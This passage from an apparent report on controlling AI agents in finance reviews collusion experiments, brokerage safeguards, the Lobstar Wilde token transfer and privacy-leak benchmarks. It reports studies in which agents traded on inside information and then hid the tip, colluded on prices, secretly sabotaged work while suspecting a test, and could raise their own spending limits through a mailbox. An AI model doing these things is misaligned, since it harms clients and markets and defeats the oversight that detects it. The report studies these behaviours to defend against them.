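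In some markets the programs learned to punish cheating. After an unusually large price movement, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and then returned to smaller orders. In the example, a cheat would gain $2,250 once and then lose $2,000 in each of two competitive rounds, so cheating wouldn't pay. Punishment works only if there is little random trading, because otherwise a program can't reliably tell whether its rival caused a price jump. It also requires many investors who ignore information, since their trades keep the informed traders' orders from moving the price too much. In one such market, the programs earned about 10% more than competing traders would, roughly three quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. The extra profit vanished when Dou and colleagues hid the last price from the programs.

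In other markets the programs traded cautiously because of a learning error, which the paper calls over-pruning. A large order loses a lot of money if random trades push the price the wrong way. The program then gives that order size a low score and stops using it, so it never corrects the score for bad luck. A lucky gain doesn't have a lasting effect, because the program keeps using the order until its score falls to a realistic level. Over time, the programs abandon large orders that would have been profitable on average, without either having to punish the other.

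| Random trading | Investors who ignore information | How the programs keep profits high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Many | They punish large price movements |
| High | Many | They wrongly abandon large orders |
| Low or high | Few | They wrongly abandon large orders |

With many of these investors in the market, the extra profit was largest when random trading was very low or very high. The programs took about 20 million to 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. They all used the same algorithm and settings, which made the result easier to reach but wasn't strictly necessary. Dou and colleagues suggest that trading firms could become alike in the same way if their systems use the same underlying models.

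*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. The objection has some force for over-pruning, in which neither program deters the other from anything. It is weaker where the programs punish cheating, since cartels use the same method to keep their members from cheating. Other investors get a worse price in both cases. Whether the law can punish such an outcome when no person intended it is a separate question.

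### Whether language-model agents collude

Language-model agents have coordinated in some simulated markets. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded over 30 rounds. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit made it start sooner and become stronger.

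High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an agent may just be bad at setting them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore tested whether agents punish a rival for competing harder. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to compete harder for a round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their trading market was much like the one Dou and colleagues used.

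No language model punished a rival in that market unless its instructions told it to. GPT-5.5 traded at about the competitive level. Qwen3-8B used much the same order sizes in a market with little random trading and in one with a lot, which made it seem to compete fiercely in the first and collude in the second. Giving Qwen3-8B traders a message channel didn't change the result. They often proposed acting together, but never threatened each other or responded when one deviated.

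The evidence is less reassuring for agents that set prices. GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, which can make undercutting unprofitable, although it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to copy the cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the trained model competing against each other could hold prices high and make a 10% cut unprofitable, although nobody had trained them to form a cartel. A firm that trains its agent on profit could therefore create this behaviour by accident, particularly if its competitors use the same agent.

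### Contrived scenarios and models that recognise a test

Shkolnikov objects that the 2023 experiment gave GPT-4 a role, a motive and an opportunity, so the model may only have continued a story the researchers had begun. He compares the model to a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. The program will trade and deny it a quarter of the time without intending to deceive anyone.

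This is a good argument against inferring that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own. It is less comforting to a compliance officer, because Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm whatever its cause. Real firms also set targets, have bad quarters and receive tips, so an agent at work could face a similar situation. The objection also applies less to the experiment by Ling and colleagues, because their two sets of runs differed only in whether the target rose.

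Another concern, as with GPT-6 Astra, is that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, assessed in May 2026, recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had tested before. A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, if it treats the scenario as fiction and plays the villain.

Lynch and colleagues have a little evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In a scenario about sabotage at an AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to show whether suspicion made a difference, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce failures.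 Rates from such tests are a poor forecast of how often a deployed agent will break a rule, but the tests help to identify the conditions that make it more likely.

### Prohibitions, restricted lists and surveillance

An explicit prohibition is easy to add and worth including. It should name the conduct, such as trading on a tip about an unannounced merger, and give the agent an alternative, such as reporting the tip to the compliance department. It should also tell the agent to say when it can't reach a target within the rules. The person who sets the target can help by checking that a permitted trade could achieve it.

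A prohibition may fail when the pressure is greatest. In the harshest scenario that Onyame and colleagues tested, with survival at stake, teams of agents given ethical instructions still traded on the tip and kept up the lie in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. Additional training helped far more than instructions. The researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty, none involving trading, and then used a smaller honest model to correct them as they wrote. This cut the teams' rate from 80% to 3%, with little loss of ability on standard tests. Most brokers that rent a model from an AI company can't use this method because they can't retrain the model.

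A hard limit can enforce a numerical rule however much pressure the agent is under to break it. If the order system calculates the portfolio's share of risky assets and rejects any purchase that would take it above 20%, an agent whose target is impossible within that limit will miss the target. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, already requires brokers with market access to have controls of this kind. The controls must block erroneous or excessive orders before they reach the market, as well as orders in securities that the person trading is restricted from buying or selling.

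A restricted list applies the same approach to inside information. It names the companies whose securities a firm won't trade, often because the firm is advising them on a deal. Software rejects an agent's order before it leaves the firm if the issuer is on the list. The check should cover the company's bonds and options as well as its shares, since an agent that can't buy the shares may try an option instead. The rejection message shouldn't give the reason, because "restricted: pending merger" would reveal the inside information to the agent.

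The list can stop a trade even if the agent has read the tip and ignored every instruction about it. But it covers only companies the compliance department knows to restrict. In the 2023 scenario, the tip came in a message from another trader. A list would have blocked the purchase if the firm was already advising on the merger, but probably not if the trader had heard the news from a friend. An agent could also use the tip to buy a competitor that isn't on the list. Keeping inside information away from the agent reduces both problems.

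Order surveillance can catch some of what gets past the list. Compliance staff already look for well-timed purchases before major announcements. A firm can also save the context behind each of its agents' orders and search it for the tip, which it can't do with a human trader's memory. The firm shouldn't rely on the agent's account of the trade, because the agents in the rerun experiment nearly always hid the tip after using it. An alarm that depends on a gradual rise in violations may be too slow. Most models in the test by Ling and colleagues went from no violations to almost constant ones as soon as the target changed, so staff should look more closely at orders after any such change.

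Collusion is harder to detect, since no single firm's records show how competing agents respond to one another. Exchanges and regulators can detect it more easily because they see orders from many firms. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a study in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. In the experiments by Tran and Yu, several models wrote about price wars they never started. A firm can learn more by running copies of its agent against one another in a simulated market, forcing one copy to compete harder, and watching how the others respond.

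## Limiting the money and systems an agent can reach

A hard limit still works when an agent has misunderstood its instructions or lost part of its context. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens quoted at several hundred thousand dollars, and nothing in its wallet software stopped the transfer.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent Lobstar Wilde with the OpenClaw framework. He gave it a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, access to trading services and an account on the social network X. He told the story in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, writing as pashpashpash. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he announced on 20 February that he had told the agent to make no mistakes and that it would document its journey to becoming a millionaire.

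Strangers soon created a memecoin, a token that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble, and named it after the agent. They also gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent developed its own habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token when someone on X begged it for money, then sending them the tokens with a mocking remark.

The agent stopped responding within days. Its message history contained a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every request. OpenClaw normally summarises older messages when a session gets long, and first prompts the model to save anything important to disk. This session crashed before that happened. When Pash tried to start the summary himself, the provider rejected that request too, and he had to open a new session.

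The agent's files on disk survived, including its personality, long-term notes and notes on its tools. The agent had never written the size and origin of its token holding to a file, so they were lost with the context. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. It recovered its habit of giving tokens to beggars this way, but not the state of its wallet.

A user then asked for 4 SOL (the Solana network's currency, worth about $320 in total) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and then checked its balance. It assumed that all 52 million tokens came from this purchase and sent them all. If it had also checked the balance before buying, it could have calculated how many tokens it had just bought.

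Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported a different explanation, in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. The smaller number is a plausible gift, since $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 to 63,000 tokens at the reported prices. Pash's explanation is more likely, because the transfer emptied the wallet and an error of three decimal places would match the whole balance only by coincidence. However, it doesn't explain why the model didn't detect that $300 had apparently bought about a thousand times too many tokens.

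### What the agent lost, and the limit it needed

Pash valued the tokens at roughly $450,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and Sikder at about $250,000. Each figure is the number of tokens multiplied by a quoted price, but nobody could have sold 5% of the supply at that price, because selling so many tokens pushes the price down. The recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes and reportedly received around $40,000, between 9% and 16% of those valuations. Pash had paid almost nothing for the tokens. The publicity brought in trading fees, and the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

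The $50,000 deposit didn't limit the loss, because the tokens arrived later as a gift, but a cap on the dollar value of each transfer would have. The agent's gifts were usually worth a few hundred dollars, so a $1,000 cap would have allowed them and blocked this transfer at any of the three valuations. A list of approved recipients would have been less useful, since the agent was supposed to give money to strangers.

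Companies that provide wallets for agents already offer spending caps. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* can limit spending per session and per transaction. Circle, which issues the digital currencies USDC and EURC, lets developers set limits per transaction, day, week and month. Circle's limits apply only to those two currencies, so they wouldn't have stopped a transfer of memecoins. A wallet should count every asset toward its cap and block transfers of any asset it can't price.

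### Robinhood's agentic accounts

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect outside agents to a separate account. Customers decide how much money to put in, and the agent can trade only with that money. They receive a notification of every trade, can follow the agent's activity and profits in the app, and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

The agent's tools also limit what it can do. An early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools. Eight looked up information or simulated an order, and the other two placed and cancelled orders. None of them could withdraw money.

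The separation limits where an agent can trade, but not which accounts it can read. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the account numbers, positions, balances and order histories of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Robinhood set stricter limits for the agent credit card it launched on the same day. According to *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent can access only its own virtual card, and the customer sets a spending limit and can require her approval for each purchase.

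At first, agents could trade only shares. They can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, but can't place options orders that combine several contracts. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its app and need no outside connection. The company also plans Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, even overnight.

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approvals as on by default for the built-in agents. For outside agents, they were off by default and not yet available to everyone when Inskip (2026) tested them for *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, published on 2 November. When approvals are on, the agent only proposes a trade, and the customer places it herself in the app. A customer who wants a Loop to trade while she sleeps will presumably have to turn approvals off.

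Reports differ on whether customers can also limit the size of an order. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that users can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Inskip found no order cap that Robinhood itself enforces. Both could be right if the limit is only an instruction that customers give the agent, which the agent could ignore or lose. Until Robinhood documents a cap, it is safer to assume that one order can use the whole balance.

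Customers have adopted the accounts quickly. The comparison site Finder, which earns money from featured partners, cites Robinhood's figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 per customer. Robinhood also announced that agents were using its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts reported these uses as transactions, but they include looking up a share price, so the number of trades must be much lower.

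### How other brokers restrict agents

Inskip connected agents to funded accounts at seven US brokers and compared what each broker would allow. Three of them show how much the designs differ:

| Broker and connection | Where the agent trades | Limit on size | Who submits the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | Separate funded account | The account's balance | The agent, unless approvals are on |
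| Interactive Brokers, standard | Nowhere, since it only drafts orders | None documented | The customer |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Separate partition funded with cash | The partition's balance | The agent |
| Webull, local server | Customer's main account | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order by default | The agent |

Webull also has a hosted server, which since 29 September has held every order until the customer confirms it in Webull. One broker can therefore offer both a fairly safe connection and a much less restricted one, so customers need to know which one their agent uses.

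Interactive Brokers added Autonomous Trading in October. According to its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, customers must first approve and submit at least ten of the agent's orders over two weeks. The agent can then trade shares and some options in the partition, without margin loans or short selling. Ten trades are useful practice but weak evidence that the agent is reliable, because an agent that makes a serious mistake in 5% of its trades would still get through ten without one about 60% of the time.

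The broker tastytrade requires an agent to simulate each order before placing it. The simulation returns a code that expires after 60 seconds and works only for that exact order, so the agent can't simulate an order for one share and then submit one for a thousand. But the agent requests and uses the code without any human involvement, as tastytrade acknowledges. A check like this would probably not have stopped the transfer by Lobstar Wilde, which sent exactly the number of tokens it had decided to send.

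### Read-only access

Many useful jobs don't require the ability to trade. An agent can use read-only tools to explain a portfolio's risks, watch for price changes or prepare a tax summary. If the broker gives the agent no tool for placing orders, it can't place them through that connection, even by mistake.

Webull has a read-only mode, and tastytrade has a setting that withholds all 14 tools that can change the account. Charles Schwab plans to offer agents only balances and research at first, according to Inskip. Interactive Brokers' standard connection also lets the agent prepare an order and leave it for the customer.

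Starting with read-only access also lets the customer test the agent. She can ask for her positions and compare the answer with the broker's app. If the agent misreads them, she finds out without losing money. However, read-only access does not keep her data confidential, because the agent can disclose the contents of any account it can read.

Inside a firm, the same approach applies to databases and other systems. An agent that looks for mismatches between two sets of trade records needs to read both and write a report. If the databases block any changes the agent tries to make, the firm doesn't have to rely on it to leave the records alone.

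### Separate credentials

An agent that logs in with its user's password can usually do everything the user can. If the agent has its own credentials, it can have fewer permissions, and the user can revoke its access without locking herself out. Records can also show which orders came from the agent. For example, tastytrade marks every order that comes through its agent server, and the agent can't remove the mark.

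Interactive Brokers has customers log in on its own page, so the AI company never receives the password. Each authorisation covers only one account. But the broker warns in its disclosures that linking an AI provider, including a browser-based agent, gives the provider full control of the account "without any controls or limits". The warning is inconsistent with the restrictions on Autonomous Trading, but it makes sense for an agent that operates the broker's website while the customer is logged in. The website can't easily distinguish that agent from the customer, so restrictions on the agent connection don't apply.

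Credentials should also stay out of the model's context, where they could end up in a log or a message. Coinbase stores a wallet's secret keys in its own systems, so the agent can request a payment without the model ever receiving the key. A local server may offer less protection, because customers often store its keys in a file on their own computers. A coding agent that can read that file might use the key directly or raise the limits in the server's settings.

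Even a well-designed spending limit can fail if the agent has access to other systems. Circle, for example, emails a code to confirm changes to its spending policies. An agent that can read that mailbox may be able to approve a higher limit for itself. A firm should consider all of an agent's permissions together. It should also remove passwords from shared folders, since giving the agent its own credentials won't help much if it can find an employee's.

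Revoking an agent's access stops new requests but may leave earlier orders in place. At Interactive Brokers, pending and partly filled orders stay active after the customer disconnects the agent. She has to cancel them separately, but cancelling a stop order that would sell a falling share exposes her to a larger loss.

### What a separate account protects

Suppose a customer has $420,000 with a broker. She moves $20,000 in cash to a separate account for her agent and leaves the rest where it is. If the agent can only buy shares with the cash in its account, its trades can't cost her more than $20,000, or just under 5% of her money, even if it fails in a way she didn't foresee.

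The agent can still lose much of that money through trades that look harmless one at a time. Each time it buys shares and sells them again, it pays the spread, which is the difference between the prices at which the market will sell and buy. Suppose this and other costs come to 0.1% per round trip, and the agent uses the whole balance each time. The first round trip costs $20. After 500, with no change in share prices, the account contains:

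$20,000 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ $12,130

After 500 round trips, the agent has used up about 39% of the deposit, even though no order was larger than $20,000. At ten a day, this would take 50 trading days. A strict cash account would slow the agent down, because US shares take a business day to settle and the broker restricts trading with money that hasn't arrived. The agent could then turn over the full balance only about once a day, so 500 round trips would take around two years. Cryptocurrency trades can settle almost at once, so this delay may not apply to them.

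If an agent can borrow, it can lose more than the customer's deposit. For example, it might add a $20,000 loan to her $20,000 deposit and buy $40,000 of shares. If the shares fall by 60%, they are worth $16,000. After selling them to repay the loan, she has lost her whole deposit and still owes $4,000.

Short selling has no fixed maximum loss. To sell short, the agent borrows shares, sells them, and must buy them back later. If it shorts 400 shares at $50, it receives $20,000. If a takeover offer then raises the price to $150, buying the shares back costs $60,000. The loss is $40,000, twice the deposit. A broker will often try to close such a position earlier, but if the price jumps overnight, it can't buy the shares at the previous day's price.

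The possible loss varies more with options. An agent that buys a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price, can lose only what it paid. An agent that sells one must deliver the share at that price if the buyer uses that right. Suppose an agent receives $2,000 for call options on 1,000 shares it doesn't own, with a set price of $50. If the share price rises to $150, the agent has to buy the shares for $150,000 and sell them to the option holder for $50,000, so it loses $98,000 after counting the $2,000. If it already owned the shares, it would miss the gain above $50 a share but wouldn't need another $100,000 to cover the difference.

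Interactive Brokers excludes margin loans and short selling from its partition. Robinhood lets agents buy shares but not short them, though its general disclosure warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. A customer should confirm that the agent can't borrow, and can't sell options without the shares or cash to back them, before she treats her deposit as the most she can lose. She should also turn off any automatic transfers into the account. Profits and gifts also increase the amount at risk, as they did for Lobstar Wilde, so she may want to withdraw them from time to time.

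### Limits on orders, days and instruments

A cap on each order reduces the damage from one bad decision. If the customer in the example limits her agent to $2,000 per order, 500 round trips cost at most $1,000 instead of about $7,870. The cap also gives her time to react to the first mistake. But an agent can get around the cap, even unintentionally, by splitting a $20,000 purchase into ten orders.

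A daily limit caps the agent's total purchases. If the agent may buy at most $4,000 of shares a day, only two of ten $2,000 orders will go through. A limit on losses also helps. With a daily loss limit of 2%, the agent that traded its full $20,000 would stop after about 20 round trips, having lost around $400. The customer would then have a reason to check its activity, which a long series of $20 losses might not have given her.

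The software has to limit the risk of an order, which can be much larger than its price. A $10,000 cap on price would allow the sale of the call options in the earlier example, because the agent received only $2,000 for them. By default, tastytrade instead limits each order to $50,000 of buying power, the amount of the customer's funds that the broker reserves for the position. This comes closer to measuring the risk, but $50,000 is more than many small investors own. Inskip notes that customers can lower the limit.

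A list of approved instruments prevents an agent from buying the wrong thing, which limits on money don't do. Webull lets customers restrict trading to symbols they choose. If the list contains only five broad index funds, the agent can't buy the wrong company's shares because it confused two tickers, or put $2,000 into an obscure share it found on social media. The list also makes the agent less useful for finding new investments. A customer who wants suggestions could let the agent research any instrument but review each one herself before adding it to the list.

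Fixed restrictions can provide some of these limits for customers who never change the settings. Interactive Brokers, for instance, excludes penny stocks from autonomous trading. These very cheap shares often have wide spreads, so even a modest order can be expensive. An approved list should also exclude funds that use borrowing to multiply daily market movements, unless the customer specifically wants them.

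Lower limits block more trades, including some good ones. The customer can begin with limits just above the size and number of trades she expects, then raise them if the agent regularly reaches them for sensible reasons. She should change the limits herself, outside the agent's session, because an agent with an ambitious target may well propose a higher limit to help it reach that target.

### The US market access rule

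The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers orders from both people and agents. The SEC adopted it in 2010, when some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking the orders first. The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. This isn't always the customer's own broker, because a retail broker may route its orders through another firm.

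The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop several kinds of order before they reach the market:

| What the controls must prevent | How an agent might cause it |
|---|---|
| Orders beyond a credit or capital limit that the broker has set in advance | It tries to buy $2 million of shares for a customer with $400,000 |
| Orders with an unreasonable price or size | It requests 41,000 shares instead of 41 |
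| Apparent duplicates | A confirmation arrives late, and it submits the order again |
| Orders in securities that the customer may not trade | It tries to buy shares on a restricted list |
| Use of the trading system by people or accounts without authorisation | It connects with credentials that belong to someone else |

The broker must also send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they meet the rule's requirements. The controls must remain under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for some checks by another broker. The broker therefore can't rely on a limit in the customer's agent or on a promise from the AI company. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital, whose faulty software had flooded the market with orders.

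Brokers therefore already have years of experience with much of the protection that agents need. However, the rule is meant to protect the market and the broker from dangerous orders, while a customer also needs protection from ordinary orders she didn't want. A broker's credit limit for someone with $400,000 will probably allow an order for $100,000, even if she told her agent to keep each purchase below $2,000. If the agent sells her whole portfolio at market prices, every order may pass the broker's checks.

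The rule also leaves the limits largely to the broker. A size check that suits a hedge fund may be far too loose for a retail customer's agent, so a broker could set lower thresholds for agent connections. It could also watch for patterns such as hundreds of round trips that earn nothing. Neither change would protect a cryptocurrency wallet like Lobstar Wilde's, because a transfer between wallets doesn't pass through a broker's connection to an exchange.

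### Human approval and its weaknesses

Human approval can catch mistaken orders that fall within every numerical limit. If a customer asks an agent for a safer portfolio and then gets a request to approve the sale of all her holdings, she can see that this isn't what she meant. The approval should take place in the broker's app, because the agent's own description of the order may be wrong.

But a person can also approve a bad order that looks sensible. Inskip told Claude she expected USO, a fund that tracks the oil price, to reach $140 within two weeks. She asked it to draft an options trade and let it choose the expiry date. Claude chose options expiring on 21 August rather than 14 August, partly because they offered an extra week for the same cost. But the extra week was a disadvantage for this trade, which combined buying one call option with selling another. If USO reached $140 on 13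 August, the position would have been worth about $8.30 per share with the earlier date and $6.30 with the later one.

Inskip, who has 15 years of experience in brokerage and trading strategy, found the mistake. Many customers would have missed it, and the approval screen couldn't have flagged it because the order itself was valid. An approval step works best for problems the user can recognise, such as an order for the wrong company or for far too much money.

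People also pay less attention when they have to approve things often. Direct evidence about agents' trades is scarce, but approval fatigue has long been known in other fields. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of the overrides were correct because the warnings were often irrelevant, but frequent false alarms make it easier to dismiss an important one.

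The design of a warning can greatly affect whether people heed it. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. The two browsers also had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that people ignore every warning.

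A trading agent could easily produce too many approval requests. If it proposes 30 trades a day and the customer spends a minute on each, reviewing them takes her half an hour. Most of the trades will probably be fine, so after a week she may be approving them from the notification without reading the order. Prices can also move before she responds, so an approval should expire quickly or include a price limit.

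Requiring approval only for unusual or irreversible actions makes more sense, with hard limits on the rest. The customer could allow purchases of up to $2,000 in approved funds, with a daily total of $4,000, and require approval for anything else. Without the daily total, an agent could avoid needing approval by splitting an order. Under such a rule, Lobstar Wilde could have kept giving away $300 at a time, and Pash would have had one request to review.

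That request would need to show how much the transfer is worth, what share of the user's holding it represents and whether the recipient is new. "Send 52,439,000 tokens?" might not have alarmed someone who didn't know the price, but "Send your entire holding, worth about $441,000, to a new recipient?" would have been much harder to approve by accident. For a share order, the request would need to show the total cost, the proportion of the account involved and any loan required, all calculated by the broker's software.

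## Keeping client and firm information confidential

Limits on orders and spending don't restrict what an agent can read. An agent with no trading tools could still email one client's holdings to another client, and the firm can't cancel that email as it might cancel an order. Outsiders can steal data by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, but an agent can also leak a great deal while doing an ordinary task for an honest user.

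### One email and six ways to leak

Suppose an adviser at a bank asks an agent to write to client A before her annual review. The agent needs about a dozen fields from her file, including her email address, holdings, return and fees for the year, investment goal and meeting time.

The agent can search the whole client database, which has 40 fields for each of 3,000 clients. It needs about 12 of those 120,000 fields. The rest include Social Security numbers, bank details and advisers' notes on divorces and illnesses. The agent can also open a folder belonging to the bank's deal team, which is working on an unannounced takeover of a company called Heron. Client A owns Heron shares.

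| Route | What the agent might do | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving too much | Search for "Heron" to describe her holding, and open the deal folder | The takeover, to the adviser |
| Wrong recipient | Copy in her ex-husband, whose address is still on an old joint account | Her finances, to him |
| Carrying information between clients | Write to client B in the same session and reuse a paragraph | Her holdings or health, to client B |
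| Memory and logs | Save a note about the takeover for next time | The takeover, to anyone who can read the notes |
| Outside providers | Send its context to the model company and her portfolio to a charting service | Potentially everything it has read |
| Its own searches | Look up how to sell a large block of her shares | A pending order, to the search company |

Retrieving too much makes the other leaks worse, because each extra file the agent opens is one more it could disclose. Many agents also send the accumulated context to the model provider at every step. If the agent opens the deal folder by mistake at the second step, the provider may receive the folder's contents again at each later step.

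The agent could also misuse the takeover without disclosing it, by advising client A not to sell her Heron shares yet.

### When sharing information becomes a leak

A ban on sharing personal information would make the review email impossible, so the agent needs a way to tell proper sharing from a leak. Most recent tests use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines a leak as a flow of information that breaks the norms under which someone gave it. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but wouldn't expect a bank's loan officer to receive.

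The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which the sender shares it. Suppose client A tells her adviser that she is ill, so that he keeps more of her money in cash. He can properly tell the colleague who manages her account while he is away. But if the agent tells the bank's life insurance team, it breaks the terms on which she shared the information, even though the information never leaves the bank.

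A label such as "sensitive" therefore isn't enough to decide whether a fact can be shared, because the same fact may be appropriate to share with one recipient but not another. A filter that searches for forbidden words isn't enough either, because vague wording can still reveal confidential information. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used the phrase "medical hardship" in a message to a hospital that was owed money and could look up the rest in its own records. Similarly, if the bank emails client A that it can't discuss Heron this month, she might guess that a deal is coming.

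### How often agents overshare

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), an early test, used a simpler standard than contextual integrity. It tested data minimisation, the principle that an agent should use sensitive information only when its task requires it. The 246 tasks were set on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and the code-sharing site GitLab. Each task came with a chat, email thread or note that mixed useful facts with private ones. In one task, an agent asked to comment on a piece of code also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

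GPT-4o leaked private information in 36% of the tasks, GPT-4o mini in 46% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. These models date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between types of task is more useful. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Client A's email is much more like the forum posts than the wish lists.

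A model's answers to questions about privacy are a poor guide to whether it will protect private information during a task. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it should share a fact, it answered correctly 91.5% of the time, but it protected the private facts in only 64% of the tasks. The two Llama models did better in the tasks than on the questions. The paper reports a much larger gap for every model, but it appears to have compared the answers with task success rates by mistake.

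*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied contextual integrity to office work. In each of 125 tasks, the agent's searches found four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't receive. The nine models leaked at least one item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the necessary information, so an agent can have a low leak rate simply because it shares less overall. GPT-5 passed on 93% of the necessary information and leaked in 27.8% of tasks.

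Users can unintentionally make leaks more likely. GPT-5 leaked more often when the user stressed the task's importance and asked it to be thorough. When the user also listed places to look, its leak rate nearly doubled. An adviser who tells an agent to check client notes, old emails and meeting transcripts gives it more chances to include information it should leave out.

Real assistants also do many tasks in a row. Staab and colleagues built PrivacyBench, which has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving email, calendars, notes and social media. New messages arrive between tasks, and a hidden list specifies who may know each sensitive fact. The researchers also designed PrivacyFlow, a planning process to reduce leaks.

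| Model | Tasks without a leak | Whole sequences without a leak | Whole sequences without a leak, using PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 51.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 52.9% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 13.0% | 58.8% |

The chance of at least one leak rises quickly as an agent completes more tasks. If an agent avoids a leak in 88.2% of tasks, and the tasks are independent, it will complete six without a leak only 47% of the time (0.882⁶). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so slightly more often, 51.6% of the time.

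At least 85% of each model's leaks happened in tasks it completed successfully. An adviser who checks only that the email went out and contained the right figures would therefore miss most leaks. The leak rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately placed sensitive facts next to the ones the agents needed. Language models also wrote the scenarios and judged the results.

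### Whether instructions and planning help

A general instruction to protect privacy has little effect. When Staab and colleagues added one for three models, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction reduced GPT-5's leak rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the agent then passed on only 81% of the information the recipients needed.

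More specific instructions may work better. Zharmagambetov and colleagues listed the kinds of information to protect and added worked examples, which cut GPT-4o's disclosure rate from 36% to 8.5%. A firm could do the same with examples from its own client emails.

PrivacyFlow makes the agent plan before it acts. The agent lists each piece of information it intends to send, along with its source and recipient, and considers what the recipient could work out from it. It then sends the information, removes part of it, blocks the action or asks the user. With PrivacyFlow, sequences took Gemini 3.8 Flash about four times as long, and most models completed less of their work. Nothing outside the model enforces the plan, so the agent can still depart from it.

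Asking the user can prevent more leaks, but some models ask far too often. GPT-5.4 consulted a simulated user in 89% of tasks, which would probably cause approval fatigue in a real adviser.

### Shared agents and shared memory

A firm may give a whole team one agent, or several agents with a shared memory. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in 265 workplace scenarios, none of them at a brokerage. They labelled each fact by whether it should affect the task and which employees may know it.

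In the first test, a single agent had access to everything and was told to prioritise privacy. When it gathered material for a decision, it included between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 50% (Kimi K2.5) of the facts it should have left out. Claude Fable 5.1 included 40%. These figures describe the agent's working summary, not leaked emails, and count a fact if it appeared in any of three runs.

Giving each employee a separate agent, with access only to that employee's information, reduced the average from 37% to 19%. The agents also missed more of the facts they needed, because they had to request them from one another.

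The agents almost never included personal facts unrelated to the task. In a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 0.2%, compared with 36% for private details attached to a useful fact. An agent telling an accountant about client A's share sale probably won't mention the client's holiday plans, but it is much more likely to say that she is selling because of her divorce, which the accountant doesn't need to know.

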